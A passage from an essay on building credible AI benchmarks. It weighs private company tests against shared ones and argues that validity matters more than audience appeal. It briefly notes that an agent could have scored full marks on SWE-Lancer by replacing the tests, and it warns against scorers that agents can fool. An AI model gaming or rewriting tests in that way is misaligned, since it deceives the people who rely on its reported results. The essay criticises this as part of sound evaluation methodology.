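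A company's private test can start small. Burnham suggests that people who spend half a day trying and failing to get an AI system to do something they want already have the beginnings of a benchmark. The company's staff know what good work looks like, and they can inspect every file and question every grade. Developers are also less likely to have trained on unpublished internal work, provided the company doesn't let its model supplier keep the data.

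But the result convinces few people outside the company. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, warns that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on. Buyers, like other outsiders, face this problem when a model developer advertises its own private results. Ghosh recommends starting from shared tasks, environments and tools, which leaves more time for expert judgment and checking. A company could do this with public software and still keep its customers' files private.

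### The case for ignoring the audience

One view is that a benchmark deserves belief only if it is valid, even if reviewers want different things and designers might be tempted to build whatever their audience finds convincing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes eight recommendations, none of which depends on who will read the result. They include defining what the benchmark measures, measuring only that, choosing representative tasks, analysing errors and justifying construct validity.

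AI companies widely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in it, so widespread acceptance was a poor sign of quality. SWE-Lancer is an even clearer warning. It tested whether models could earn $1 million from real freelance programming jobs, a question anyone can understand, yet an agent could have got full marks by replacing the tests.

Designers also know little about what their audiences want, so adapting a benchmark to its readers is largely guesswork. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) examined how developers of AI safety benchmarks understand how these are used and maintained, but it had few participants, and most came from the researchers' own professional network or social media.

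A benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support, and different reviewers need evidence for different claims. MATH can be a valid test of solving maths problems without giving the experts in the 2022 tournament a reason to change their minds about catastrophe. Designers can reasonably choose which question to test and how to explain the answer based on their audience, but they shouldn't lower the standard of evidence to suit it, for instance by choosing an impressive task with a scorer that agents can fool.

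Reviewers who can't check a benchmark's validity themselves will keep relying on reputation. NeurIPS tries to limit this by hiding authors' names from reviewers of benchmark papers. The names aren't hidden from officials, who seldom have time to read scoring code. But they can find out whether an independent auditor has examined the code and whether the audit covered the claim in their briefing.
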